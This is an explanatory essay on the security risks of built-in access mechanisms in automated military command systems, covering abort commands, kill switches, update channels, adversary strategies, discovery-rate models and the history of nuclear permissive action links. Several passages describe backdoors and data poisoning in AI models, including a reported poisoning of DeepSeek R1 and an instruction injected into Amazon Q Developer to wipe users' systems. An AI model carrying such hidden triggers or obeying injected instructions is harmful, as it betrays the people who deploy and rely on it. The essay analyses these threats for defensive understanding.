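# Security risks of built-in access mechanisms in automated military command systems

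## What built-in access mechanisms are and why they are put into command systems

A military command system consists of the people, software and communications through which orders reach forces and weapons. It is automated when software selects, routes or carries out some of those orders. A built-in access mechanism is a deliberately installed means of entering, locking, stopping or altering such a system, whether or not the system's users know about it. Examples include a code that unlocks a weapon, a signal that calls off an attack and a channel through which a manufacturer sends new software.

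Owners want these mechanisms because a weapon that nobody can stop is dangerous to its own side. One security risk is that an enemy who could convincingly send the command a general uses to halt a mistaken attack could also halt a correct one. A rival who has known about the command for years may also plan his operations around it without ever sending it. Governments keep most details of their command systems secret, so public evidence on these risks comes largely from related fields such as nuclear weapons, commercial electronics and laboratory work on AI models.

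### How an order moves through an automated system

Engineers often call these systems C3I, for command, control, communication and intelligence. *A Review on C3I Systems' Security* (Ahmad, Dharmadasa and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual sequence. Sensors and field units send reports to a control system, which uses them to estimate the situation. The system compares this estimate with the result the commander wants, generates several possible plans and picks one according to the resources available. A commander then checks the plan and issues instructions to field commanders and autonomous machines. Radio and satellite links carry the traffic, and machine-learning models help estimate the situation and choose the plan.

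*AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, illustrates what this looks like with current AI. In its example, analysts ask the software to find targets in an area. It combines intercepted enemy communications, satellite images of concealed vehicles and social media posts by civilians nearby, and returns a ranked list with a confidence level, the sources and an estimate of civilian harm for each entry. An analyst picks a target and asks for strike options, and the software pairs aircraft with munitions. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for new options using only the forces already in place. The only munition available has a larger blast radius, so the software revises its estimate of the harm. The officer, the authorising commander and a military lawyer weigh that harm against the chance that the target escapes. If they approve, the order goes to the weapon.

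In this example, software does nearly all the work before the list appears. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that it has therefore shaped the decision before a human is involved. They add that Directive 3000.09, the main US policy on autonomy in weapons, does not cover such decision-support software. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* announces similar software, a set of AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds, but states that the network does not itself select or strike targets. Both accounts can be accurate, because a commander may approve every strike and still see only the targets that the software put on the list.

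The pace of work makes the point more pressing. The Pentagon's main platform of this kind is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir developed and the US government owns. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that defence officials say they used it to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours. That averages about one target every three minutes, but many teams were presumably working in parallel, so the figure does not show how long anyone spent on a single approval.

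Software may also act alone after the approval. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* explains that Directive 3000.09 counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator. With a human-supervised weapon, an operator can watch the engagement and halt it. The directive calls for "human judgment over the use of force", but the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that this does not require manual control, because a person can assess the surroundings and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself. Software may therefore work unattended both before and after the human decision.

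US policy on military AI is changing. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine to envisage systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the defence secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

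### Five types of mechanism

The simplest built-in access mechanism is a lock that keeps a system from working until someone enters a code. The best-known example is the permissive action link, which prevents anyone from arming or launching a nuclear weapon without the right code.

A system with a stop command runs until someone intervenes. A remote disable, commonly called a kill switch, is a command sent from a distance to stop a system from working. An abort command cancels an action already under way, such as a missile's flight. The control an operator uses to halt a human-supervised weapon during an engagement is also an abort command.

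A maintenance or update channel lets someone repair or change software after delivery. Whoever controls the channel can change what the system does. In July 2025, an attacker exploited a flaw in the build process of Amazon Q Developer, a civilian coding assistant, and inserted an instruction to wipe users' systems and delete their cloud resources. The official product, which had over 964,000 installations, carried the instruction for two days. War on the Rocks reports that the instruction did no damage only because the attacker had made a syntax error. Pressure to update military software quickly is growing. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* summarises guidance, in force since September 8, 2026, that promotes faster delivery with AI but requires a human to review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to security or safety.

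Deliberately weakened encryption lets a chosen outsider read private traffic. The cipher itself can be strong, as long as the outsider has a way around it. In 1993 the US government tried to introduce the Clipper chip, an encryption device with an explicit entry point for law enforcement and national security agencies. The attempt failed, as *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) mentions in a sample passage. In a command system, the outsider may also be able to forge orders if the force uses the same keys to encrypt messages and to prove who sent them.

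The newest type is a hidden trigger in a trained model, an input that activates behaviour someone concealed there. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) gives the example of an image classifier that classifies ordinary pictures correctly but misclassifies those with an altered patch of pixels.

### Intention, knowledge and authentication

Security writers use "backdoor" for several of these types, which does not distinguish three separate questions: whether the mechanism is intentional, whether users know about it, and whether it requires authentication. Authentication is proof, usually cryptographic, that a command comes from someone entitled to give it.

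Strictly, a backdoor is a built-in access mechanism hidden from the system's users. *ROSA* (2025), a paper on finding backdoors automatically, compares it to a hidden, unguarded castle entrance that lets anyone who knows of it bypass the fortifications. One source that mentions the Clipper chip uses the term more loosely, to include openly known routes such as a manufacturer's means of restoring a lost password. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) also includes weaknesses that arise in a model without anyone planting them. This broader definition may suit researchers testing models for exploitable behaviour, but it suits an army less well, because an army that finds a planted mechanism also has to ask who planted it and where else that person has been.

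Unlike a built-in access mechanism, an accidental flaw is not put into a system on purpose. Ahmad and colleagues define a vulnerability as any weakness, fault or loophole that an attacker can exploit. One of their examples is a monitoring program that did not record failed logins, so an intruder's attempts could go unnoticed. Deliberate backdoors and accidental flaws can be hard to tell apart. *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021), a report by the software platform GitHub, warns that a good backdoor can look exactly like a programming mistake. GitHub's analysts examined a random sample of 521 security advisories and linked 17 per cent of them to explicitly malicious behaviour. A backdoor successfully disguised as a mistake would be counted in the other 83 per cent, so the 17 per cent figure is probably better treated as a minimum than as an estimate. The Amazon case involved both categories,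 since an accidental flaw let the attacker into a channel that the company had built on purpose.

Hidden functions can also look like legitimate ones. The code for a remote maintenance account, for example, may be the same whether or not the supplier told the customer about it. *Towards a Backdoorless Network Architecture Based on Remote Attestation and Backdoor Inspection* (2020) attributes the difficulty of detecting backdoors, compared with ordinary malicious software, to this resemblance. It acknowledges that existing methods miss some backdoors and cannot guarantee that a system has none.

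Whether an access mechanism authenticates its users is separate from whether it is secret. A factory password that nobody has changed may appear in the public manual, where it keeps out almost no one. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) defines a hidden model backdoor that requires a secret "backdoor key", which its owner uses to compute the small change to an input that triggers it. An openly known abort command can also be very hard to forge if its designers did the cryptography properly.

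Dependence on a supplier is also different from a built-in access mechanism. A military can lose a company's software, spare parts or support in a dispute over terms even if its equipment contains no secret code. The two are easy to confuse in practice. In a 2026 dispute over contract terms with the AI company Anthropic, for example, the US defence secretary sought to apply a label meant to guard against foreign sabotage, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026).

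### Who installs them, and why

The owner of a weapon wants to prevent unauthorised or mistaken use. US policy explicitly requires weapons to be designed to prevent it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, Directive 3000.09 requires tests to show that a weapon completes its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, and that it ends the engagement if it cannot. Commanders also want to be sure that subordinates, human or otherwise, will act only on proper orders.

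A state that sells aircraft or missiles abroad may instead want some control over how the buyer uses them, and in particular a way to make them ineffective against itself or its allies. The buyer wants weapons free of such control, which gives the exporter a motive to keep any such device secret.

Suppliers mostly want access for ordinary commercial reasons, such as fixing faults and restoring lost passwords. Even innocent access routes matter a great deal because they tend to reach every copy of the product. Consolidation and wider use leave an intruder with fewer systems to break into and make each one more valuable to him. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* quotes the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems. Before October 2026, only certain Marine Corps commands could use Maven, over a single secret-level network. Terrill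 writes that the whole service can now use it through any applicable network.

An insider already has legitimate access and may misuse it for money, out of conviction or on behalf of a foreign intelligence service. An outsider can get the same access by hijacking an insider's account, which GitHub's report describes as the usual way for an attacker to gain the right to change a project's source code. A hostile manufacturer can put the mechanism into a chip or into firmware (the software stored inside a device) before the product reaches the customer, then wait, perhaps for years, until spying or sabotage becomes worthwhile. *ROSA* notes that a single firmware backdoor could compromise millions of devices.

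A backdoor can also be installed in an AI model by someone with no access to the factory or the staff. *AI Integrity*, from the policy institute IAPS, reports that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted a backdoor in the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 by leaving text in public code repositories that supplied the model's training data. This technique, called data poisoning, involves placing chosen examples in a model's training data to change its behaviour. IAPS expects that states, insiders or terrorist organisations could do much more than one person acting alone.

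### What an adversary can do with one

Suppose a headquarters directs a unit of armed drones and can send them an abort command. The control path is the route by which that command takes effect: the officer who gives it, the code that authenticates it, the radio link, and the receiver on each drone. An adversary could exploit this path in four ways.

*Seizing* means the adversary operates the mechanism himself. For example, he steals or forges the code and sends the abort command, and the drones turn back from an attack their headquarters wanted to continue.

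*Blocking* means that the adversary stops the owner from using the mechanism. He can jam the link so that the drones continue an attack that headquarters has tried to cancel. The designers could program the drones to turn back whenever they lose contact, but then jamming alone would defeat the attack and the adversary would not need the code. The choice is awkward because, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out, autonomous weapons appeal most to planners where communications are degraded or denied.

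*Observing* means he uses the mechanism to gather information. Even if he cannot read the signals, he may be able to tell from their timing that drones are in the air. If he can read them, he may learn where the drones are going and what makes headquarters call them back.

*Planning around* means that a rival times or shapes his own operation to suit a control path he knows about, without entering it. If he knows that headquarters aborts whenever civilians come near a target, he can park his launchers beside a busy road. If he knows how long an abort takes to approve, he can hold back a deception until it is too late to call the drones off. He could learn some of this from published rules. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a proposal from an advocacy group, would have Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, so that the operator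 does not become a rubber stamp. A rival could read that number in the statute. The proposal exempts time-critical defensive systems and lets commanders waive the rule, which would make the delay less harmful and also less predictable.

Strong authentication makes it much harder for an adversary to seize control, but it does not stop jamming and does little to hide how many transmissions are sent. It also offers no protection against an adversary who attacks without using the link.

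## Theory of what an adversary gains from a known control path

An access mechanism that stays in service for decades gives a rival decades to prepare against it. An ordinary software flaw usually gives a rival less time, because the owner will patch it once he finds it. But an owner will keep an abort command he still needs, and programmers deliberately carry it over when they rewrite a drone's software.

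### Why time favours the attacker

Research on accidental flaws gives some idea of how long a way into a system lasts when its developers have no reason to keep it. For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study, Ablon and Bogart (2017) obtained records of 207 exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws, from a private group code-named BUSBY. The flaws were zero-days, meaning that no public patch existed when the group found them. By 2016, outsiders had found and published 75 of them. Another 21 had disappeared from current versions because programmers had revised the code without noticing any security problem. Several people in the trade told Ablon and Bogart that revision was the more common cause, but these counts do not support this. In either case the attacker loses access, and Ablon and Bogart advise anyone planning an operation around one particular flaw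 to use it mostly for short-term plans.

Neither event removes a mechanism that the owner wants. But this contrast holds only while vendors maintain their software. Thirteen of BUSBY's flaws were in products that their vendors had stopped updating, and Ablon and Bogart call these flaws "immortal" because they will never be patched. A weapon that stays in service after its supplier stops updating its software would also have immortal flaws, and a rival could spend as long preparing to use them as it could with a built-in mechanism.

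According to *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (Lindsay, 2019), an attacker who wants to interfere with an enemy's nuclear command system first needs long reconnaissance, technical knowledge of the enemy's equipment, and enough testing and rehearsal to assure his own commanders that the operation will work. He also has to study the enemy's personnel, because they may find ways to manage without the equipment he disables. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli program that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, took many years to prepare, and Lindsay expects an attack on the command system of a working nuclear force to be even harder.

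A long-lived mechanism makes each of these steps easier. If a unit of armed drones obeys an abort command from its headquarters, for example, a rival might recover a crashed drone, or buy one through a third country, and learn how its receiver handles the command. The rival could then build copies to practise on in private, and could watch several years of exercises to find out who gives the command and how quickly it arrives.

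A rival who has a working method of exploiting the control path has good reason to save it for a day when disabling the drones would decide a battle, because the first use will probably show the owner that something is wrong. Until then, the owner sees the same perfect safety record he would see if no rival had ever looked at the mechanism, so a peacetime history without incidents is weak evidence of security.

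Lindsay gives several limits to this advantage. An attacker who keeps a foothold inside a live network has to monitor it and send it updates, and good network monitoring may catch him. War also changes the systems the attacker has studied, because equipment is damaged and the defender switches to reserve modes kept hidden in peacetime. Lindsay thinks that for complex, high-value targets the balance may favour the defender more than people usually assume.

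An owner can also replace keys, radios and software while keeping the abort command itself, which makes the rival's older knowledge of those parts out of date. His knowledge of the command's purpose, the officer who authorises it and the time approval takes is likely to stay accurate for much longer. The knowledge he gathers over time therefore helps him more with planning around a control path than with seizing it.

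### The chance of discovery over the years

A simple formula shows how a small yearly risk adds up. Let p be the chance that a rival finds a usable way into the mechanism in any one year. Assume that p never changes and that success in one year does not depend on what happened in the years before. The chance that he fails in a given year is 1 − p, and the chance that he fails for T years running is (1 − p)^T. The chance that he succeeds at some point within T years is therefore:

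P(T) = 1 − (1 − p)^T

Ablon and Bogart estimate that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.7 per cent of a stockpile of zero-day flaws in a year, which is a convenient value for p. At that rate, the chance of discovery is about 44 per cent after 10 years and 83 per cent after 30. The table shows how much this chance depends on the rate.

| Yearly chance of discovery | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 30 years |
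|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 16% | 30% | 66% |
| 5.7% | 25% | 44% | 83% |
| 12.7% | 49% | 74% | 98% |
| 21.9% | 71% | 92% | over 99% |

The other three rates come from *Taking Stock*, in which Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) counted how often two parties independently reported the same flaw. They examined 2,679 records of mostly serious flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. In 340 cases, or 12.7 per cent, a different party had submitted at least one duplicate report. The rate ranged from 3.5 per cent for OpenSSL to 21.9 per cent for Android.

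The OpenSSL figure is based on only two duplicates, and the project's records don't count Heartbleed as one. Two teams found that flaw within days of each other in 2014, after it had been in the code for years, but OpenSSL credited only one of them. Counting errors can also inflate a rate. Herr and colleagues lowered their first estimates for Chrome and Firefox, in Chrome's case partly because Google's automatic testing tool had filed duplicates of its own reports.

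These percentages are not quite yearly rates, although the table presents them that way. Herr and colleagues could count a duplicate only if it arrived between the first report and the public patch, since few people bother to report a flaw that already has a patch. Someone connected with OpenSSL suggested that this window could be as short as seven days for open-source projects. A longer window would presumably have turned up more duplicates. On the other hand, their records included only flaws that somebody had already found, and a well-hidden backdoor may be much harder to find.

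Ablon and Bogart's own data also suggest a rate above 5.7 per cent. They used survival analysis, which accounts for flaws that were still not public when the study ended, and estimated that flaws last 6.9 years on average. Half became public within about five years and three quarters within nine and a half. A steady rate of 5.7 per cent a year would give an average life of about 17 years. An average of 6.9 years corresponds to roughly 13 per cent a year, which would put the chance of discovery within 10 years at about 76 per cent.

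The gap probably comes from differences in case selection. The survival estimates exclude flaws that programmers removed unknowingly and flaws whose status was uncertain, whereas the yearly calculation keeps both groups in the stockpile. The 5.7 per cent is also a median of yearly figures that varied widely. So 44 per cent after 10 years may well be too low for the kind of flaw that Ablon and Bogart studied.

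It is harder to tell whether any of these rates applies to weapons. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* cautions that the BUSBY dataset is small and possibly unusual, and that it measures how often flaws become public. An intelligence service that finds a way into an enemy's missiles will not publish it, so such data would not include the discovery.

Thousands of outsiders examine Chrome, some for a cash reward, but few people outside the force and its suppliers ever see a missile's software, which should lower p for weapons. But a hostile state can assign a whole team to one system for years, which should raise p, and capturing a single working sample could raise it suddenly. Both datasets end by 2017, before AI models were much use for finding flaws in code.

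The formula must also be read differently when the mechanism is public. A rival who has read about an abort command in a defence journal already knows it exists, so p has to stand for his chance of obtaining a key or finding a mistake in the code that checks it. On either reading, any constant p above zero brings P(T) close to 1 if T is long enough, but the particular percentages deserve much less confidence than this general result.

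### What a shared mechanism changes

The value to an adversary of discovering a control path depends on how many weapons it gives access to. In one hypothetical fleet of a hundred drones, each drone has a 1 per cent chance of failing on a mission, independently of the others. In a second fleet of the same size, no drone fails by itself, but all hundred take commands through a single access path, which an enemy has a 1 per cent chance of seizing. Both fleets lose an average of one drone per mission, but the second loses either none or all hundred.

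The fleet with independent failures loses more than five drones on only about one mission in 1,900, and its chance of losing all hundred is 1 in 10^200, which is effectively zero. The fleet with the shared path, however, has a 1 per cent chance of losing all hundred at once.

The shared design will nonetheless look better in the maintenance records. It completes 99 missions out of 100 without losing a drone, whereas the other fleet loses at least one drone on about 63 out of 100. An official who compared a year of peacetime flights would probably choose the shared path. But he would be wrong to treat its 1 per cent failure rate as random, because the enemy can choose which mission fails.

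Splitting the fleet reduces the danger of losing all of it at once. Suppose each group of ten drones has its own control path, and an enemy has a 1 per cent chance of seizing each path. The average loss is still one drone. The chance of losing at least one group rises to nearly 10 per cent, but the chance of losing all ten falls to 1 in 10^20. This works only if the paths are independent. Separate keys protect the other nine groups when one key is stolen, but they do nothing against a flaw in receiver software that all ten groups run.

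AI models raise the same problem. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, argue that good models take so much effort to make that few exist for any one task, which creates a "predictable single point of failure". An adversary can download a public model and spend as long as it likes searching for inputs that produce wrong responses. If a military adapts the same model with further training, only a small part of the network changes, so Feldman and colleagues expect the weaknesses to remain. Their argument rests on research on civilian systems such as image classifiers, so it gives a reason to test military models but doesn't show how many of them have the problem.

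They propose developing several different models for the same task and rebuilding them regularly, so that an enemy who captures one cannot rely on what he learns from it. Lindsay similarly recommends a mixture of technologies for nuclear command, but warns that different systems are harder to integrate and that redundancy is expensive and gives staff more to process. But a single platform is easier to run, which gives militaries a strong practical reason to adopt one, as the Pentagon has done with Maven.

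### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers have long designed for rivals who have years to study a mechanism. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy obtains the whole system, provided the enemy lacks the key. Engineers now apply this principle to security systems in general, and assume that the enemy knows everything about a mechanism except its keys. If the design is sound, a rival who studies an abort command for 30 years learns nothing that the designer hadn't assumed the rival already knew.

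Relying on a secret key rather than a secret design is a strong defense against an adversary seizing the control path. A modern key is far too long to guess, and an owner who suspects a theft can issue new keys much faster than redesign every receiver. Publishing the design also lets friendly experts look for mistakes before an enemy exploits them.

Even so, the principle protects only a mechanism whose keys stay secret and whose code does what the design requires. A bribed officer can hand over a key, and a programming error can let an attacker in without one. Heartbleed was an error in encryption software that anyone could inspect, yet it went unnoticed for years. Over a service life of several decades, the owner has to keep every generation of keys safe and every version of the code free of such errors.

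The principle offers less protection against blocking, since a jammer needs no key. A key can make jamming harder if it determines how a radio hops between frequencies, because an enemy who knows everything else about the radio cannot tell which frequency comes next. If the radio uses a hundred channels, he must either spread his power across all of them or leave most of them clear. He can still succeed by using a stronger transmitter or placing one closer to the drones.

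Observing lies somewhere in between. Encryption hides the content of a command but not the burst of traffic that carries it. The owner can disguise the burst by sending dummy messages at a constant rate, so that the real command looks like all the others. Constant transmission uses radio capacity and makes the transmitter easier to locate.

Keys offer almost no protection against a rival who plans around the control path, because he never has to touch the link. The owner could keep his operating rules secret and vary them, somewhat like changing a key. But his own officers have to learn the rules, and a patient observer may infer them by watching enough exercises. Secrecy also can't remove delays caused by the speed of human judgement or the length of a radio path.

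An owner should therefore treat the design of a mechanism differently from the rules for using it. Publishing the cryptography can make the mechanism harder to seize, because more people check it, but publishing when commanders abort or how long they take mainly helps an adversary plan. A democracy may still publish some of those rules so that legislators and the public can hold commanders to them, accepting some military disadvantage.

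### Hidden compromise and nuclear deterrence

In nuclear command systems, a rival's access creates a further danger even if he never uses it. Lindsay starts from two requirements for these systems. The weapons must always be ready when a legitimate leader orders their use, and they must never be usable by accident or without authority. If an intruder can secretly disable the system, it no longer meets the first requirement, but the victim still believes that his deterrent works.

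Deterrence depends on both sides having roughly the same idea of how a war would go. A state can show an enemy its missiles without losing them, but an intruder who revealed his access to a network would lose it, because the victim would patch or reconfigure the network. Lindsay calls this the cyber commitment problem.

An invented example shows how it could lead to war. Two states dispute something worth 100 units to each of them. Each expects a 50 per cent chance of winning a war over it and expects to lose 20 units in the fighting, so war is worth 30 units to each. Both would do better with any peaceful division that gives each of them more than 30 units, which leaves a wide range of possible bargains.

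Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100 units, and one secretly gains the ability to disable the other's nuclear command. It expects a 95 per cent chance of winning a war and a loss of only 5 units, which makes war worth 90, so it will refuse any settlement that gives it less. The victim, unaware of the intrusion, still thinks war is worth 30 to itself and will not concede more than 70. No division satisfies both sides. The intruder could justify its demand by revealing what it can do, but that would destroy its advantage.

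Lindsay lists 21 ways in which cyber operations could contribute to nuclear escalation, and he considers this one the most dangerous. Most of the others require somebody to panic, misread a warning or make a mistake, but this one gives even clear-headed leaders an incentive to start a war. He thinks the risk is greatest when a state with a small arsenal and weak cyber defences faces a stronger nuclear power with good offensive skills, and gives North Korea and the United States as an example.

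An intruder's access makes a crisis worse in two related ways. The intruder knows that his access may stop working once the victim goes onto a war footing, so he has a reason to act early. A victim who discovers the intrusion cannot easily tell whether it is meant for spying or sabotage, because both begin with the same methods. He may assume sabotage even if the intruder only wanted reassurance about the state of the victim's forces.

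Lindsay writes that the difficulty of gaining covert control over a nuclear command system "cannot be overstated", and he describes all 21 scenarios as very unlikely. He expects only other nuclear powers to attempt such an operation, because an attacker would want some protection if it failed. Even so, a Cold War programme called Canopy Wing combined electronic warfare with information operations to degrade Soviet nuclear and conventional control. Warsaw Pact officials learned of it through espionage, so an attacker cannot count on keeping such a programme secret.

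The argument fits a stolen key very well, because the victim can replace the key as soon as he learns of the theft. It fits less well if an exporter has put a remote disable into chips throughout the victim's forces, since replacing them might take years. The exporter could then reveal the mechanism, prove that it works and make open threats. The victim would be in a weaker position, but both sides would know the facts, so a settlement would be easier to reach than under Lindsay's hidden compromise.

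### An illustrative decision rule

A designer still has to decide whether to include a mechanism at all. One way to frame the choice is to compare the harm that the mechanism would prevent with the losses that it would make possible. The designer includes the mechanism if:

chance of a wrongful action × chance of stopping it × harm > (chance of seizure + chance of false activation) × loss from a disabled system

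False activation means that the mechanism goes off by accident, without an attack. Suppose that the system has a 1 per cent chance of starting a wrongful attack in a given year, that the abort command would stop it 90 per cent of the time, and that the attack would do 100 units of harm. The expected benefit of the command is 0.01 × 0.9 × 100, or 0.9 units. Suppose also that the chance of seizure is 1 per cent, the chance of false activation is 0.2 per cent, and disabling the system does 50 units of harm. The expected loss is (0.01 + 0.002) × 50, or 0.6 units, which is less than the benefit, so the designer should include the command.

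If the chance of seizure is 2 per cent, the expected loss becomes 0.022 × 50, or 1.1 units, and the answer reverses. The break-even chance is 1.6 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show how precise the designer's estimate would need to be. Nobody can reliably tell a 1 per cent chance of seizure from a 2 per cent chance for a system that no enemy has yet attacked.

The discovery formula shows that whether the command is worth having can also depend on the weapon's age. Assume that a rival who has found a way in has a 3 per cent chance of using it in any given year, perhaps because that is the chance of a war. With discovery at 5.7 per cent a year, the chance of seizure in the tenth year is 44 per cent of 3 per cent, or about 1.3 per cent, and the command is still worth having. By the thirtieth year the chance is about 2.5 per cent, and the command does more harm than good. The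 harm begins to outweigh the good after about 13 years, or before the end of the sixth year if discovery is at 12.7 per cent a year. An owner who regularly replaces keys and receivers may be able to undo part of this increase in risk, so the calculation is worth repeating during a weapon's life.

The rule counts only seizure and accidents as harms, so it omits what an adversary gains by blocking the command, watching it or planning around it. Blocking also reduces the benefit, because the 90 per cent chance of stopping a wrongful attack assumes a working link. An adversary who seizes a mechanism that can redirect weapons, rather than only stop them, may do far more damage than a disabled system would.

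Expected values also hide the difference between the two drone fleets. Losing a hundred drones on the first morning of a war is probably much worse than losing one drone on each of a hundred missions, but the rule treats them as equal. A designer could assign a higher figure to losing a hundred at once, but he would have to judge how much higher. He would also have to make a moral choice about how to weigh harm to civilians against losses to his own forces.

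The probabilities may also depend on one another. A commander who trusts the abort command may launch on weaker evidence, making wrongful attacks more likely. A rival is more likely to invest in seizing a mechanism that controls a whole fleet, so a larger potential loss tends to come with a higher chance of seizure. In the nuclear case, the mere suspicion of a backdoor could change how both sides behave in a crisis.

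Finally, the rule allows only two answers, but designers usually have more. They can give each squadron its own control path, require codes from more than one person, or restrict the command to imposing a short delay, so that an enemy who seized it could hold up the fleet for a few minutes but not control it.

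## Decisions on locks and abort commands for nuclear missiles

Nuclear weapons provide the longest documented case of the trade-off between control and readiness. Lindsay described two demands, readiness for a lawful order and no use without one, which specialists call the always/never requirement. When American officials began to discuss locks around 1960, the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that "no single device can be expected to increase both safety and readiness", and gave priority to readiness.

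Locks and abort commands both make unauthorised use less likely, but a broken communication link affects them in opposite ways. A locked weapon does nothing until it receives a message, whereas a missile with an abort command keeps flying unless it receives one. An enemy therefore has different reasons to attack each mechanism.

| Mechanism | If the link fails | If an enemy obtains the code |
|---|---|---|
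| Lock | The weapon stays unusable even after a lawful order | He gains little unless he also holds the weapon or its launch controls |
| Abort command | The missile continues to its target | He can destroy or disarm a missile that its owner meant to launch |

US governments slowly accepted locks on nuclear missiles but have refused to put abort commands on operational ones. An enemy can turn a lock against its owner by blocking access to the code, for example by destroying the headquarters that holds it. Turning an abort command against its owner requires taking control of the command.

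### The decision to lock weapons in Europe

The pressure for locks came largely from Congress. At a closed hearing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962), the committee's chairman, Chet Holifield, recalled a tour of NATO bases in late 1960. Allied forces there had American warheads for their missiles and aircraft. American law required the United States to keep possession of the warheads, but Holifield said its custody was only a token. He worried about sabotage and spying in countries with unstable governments, and what he called a "Colonel's Revolt". Harold Agnew, a physicist who advised the committee, suggested an electronic device with a master control held by Americans.

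Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, described the available hardware in a memorandum attached to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). Aircraft bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get an electro-mechanical lock, which had to receive a preset number before the weapon would work. Bombs that were hard to convert would instead get a mechanical combination lock over the socket for the arming plug, without which the bomb cannot go off. Crews would keep the plugs for these bombs, and for short-range missiles and artillery shells, in safes that could destroy their contents. Wiesner had no device to offer for the Davy Crockett, a very small weapon that troops might carry close to the front.

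Early electronic permissive action links took four-digit codes, and the most recent take twelve-digit codes. Later links also limit the number of wrong guesses, which matters a great deal for a short code. With ten tries, a thief would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of opening a four-digit lock and a 1 in 100 billion chance of opening a twelve-digit one. The newest types disable the weapon after too many failures. Designers place parts of the lock deep inside the weapon so that the lock is hard to wire around.

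Wiesner listed four things a lock might do: stop a single deranged person, satisfy the legal and political need for US control, prevent American or allied troops from using a weapon without authority in a crisis or in battle, and keep a weapon useless after a foreign power or an organised group had seized it. He thought existing measures already dealt with the deranged individual, at least in part. No available device could fully protect a captured weapon, because the captors could try to bypass the lock. Wiesner wanted research on a weapon that would destroy itself if anyone tried to do so.

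Wiesner offered Kennedy five programmes. The narrowest covered the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the allied aircraft on alert, and was expected to be finished in June 1963. On June 6, 1962, Kennedy chose the widest, which covered every nuclear weapon assigned to NATO commands, whether American or allied troops held it. Wiesner estimated that it would be finished in August 1964, and the administration asked Congress for $23.3 million for the work.

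### The military objection

General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Holifield's committee that locks were useful where foreigners might get hold of a weapon. He did not want them rushed onto weapons that only Americans could reach, because a hurried device could leave the country "disarmed in effect". He said that communications in a nuclear war would be tenuous, and that the loss of one headquarters could leave American troops with weapons that did not work.

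Communications in Europe at the time gave him good reason for concern. Holifield said that one base relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach the NATO commander in Paris. The State Department's 1961 *Memorandum of Conversation, February 21, among Wohlstetter, Wiesner, Owen, and Stern* records that Wiesner himself mentioned a four-hour communication delay, although censors removed the words showing which link he meant. An intercontinental missile reaches its target in about half an hour, so a lock that waited four hours for its code would be useless for a quick response.

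Committee members shared part of the objection, even though they had promoted the locks. Holifield saw no need to accept "operational obstruction or delay" for weapons on American ships. He wanted protection against saboteurs and spies, and thought the administration had gone further than the committee intended by ordering locks for American forces as well.

Wiesner believed that the lock, which was simple, would not make the weapon itself less reliable. But the weapon would not work if communications failed and the number never came. He pointed out that any level of command could hold the number, and that in an emergency the government could release it to the American custodian beside the weapon. The weapon would then be as ready to use as an unlocked one and carry the same risks. The protection therefore depended less on the lock than on who knew the number, which nobody could determine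 by inspecting the hardware.

According to War on the Rocks, American safeguards concentrate on the period before a president authorises nuclear use, but the danger of an unauthorised launch grows after a first limited strike. Commanders then need flexibility to adapt, which conflicts with tight control over each weapon. A code released for one purpose does not stop an officer from using the unlocked weapon for another.

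### Minuteman and the eight zeros

Kennedy's order did not cover Minuteman, the intercontinental missile that the Strategic Air Command (SAC) began to deploy in the United States in 1962. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) postponed a decision on locks for these missiles until officials had considered a feasibility report. Robert McNamara, then defence secretary, later said that he had personally made sure the missiles got locks.

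*Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (Blair, 2004) gives a different account of how the locks worked in practice. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s who later campaigned for nuclear disarmament, wrote that SAC had installed the locks but set them all to zeros, because it worried more about a lock delaying a wartime launch than about an unauthorised one. Under the launch checklist, crews had to make sure that nobody had accidentally dialled in any other digit. When Blair told McNamara about this, the former secretary was outraged and asked who had authorised it.

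In January 2014, after questions from the House Armed Services Committee, the Pentagon told Congress that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

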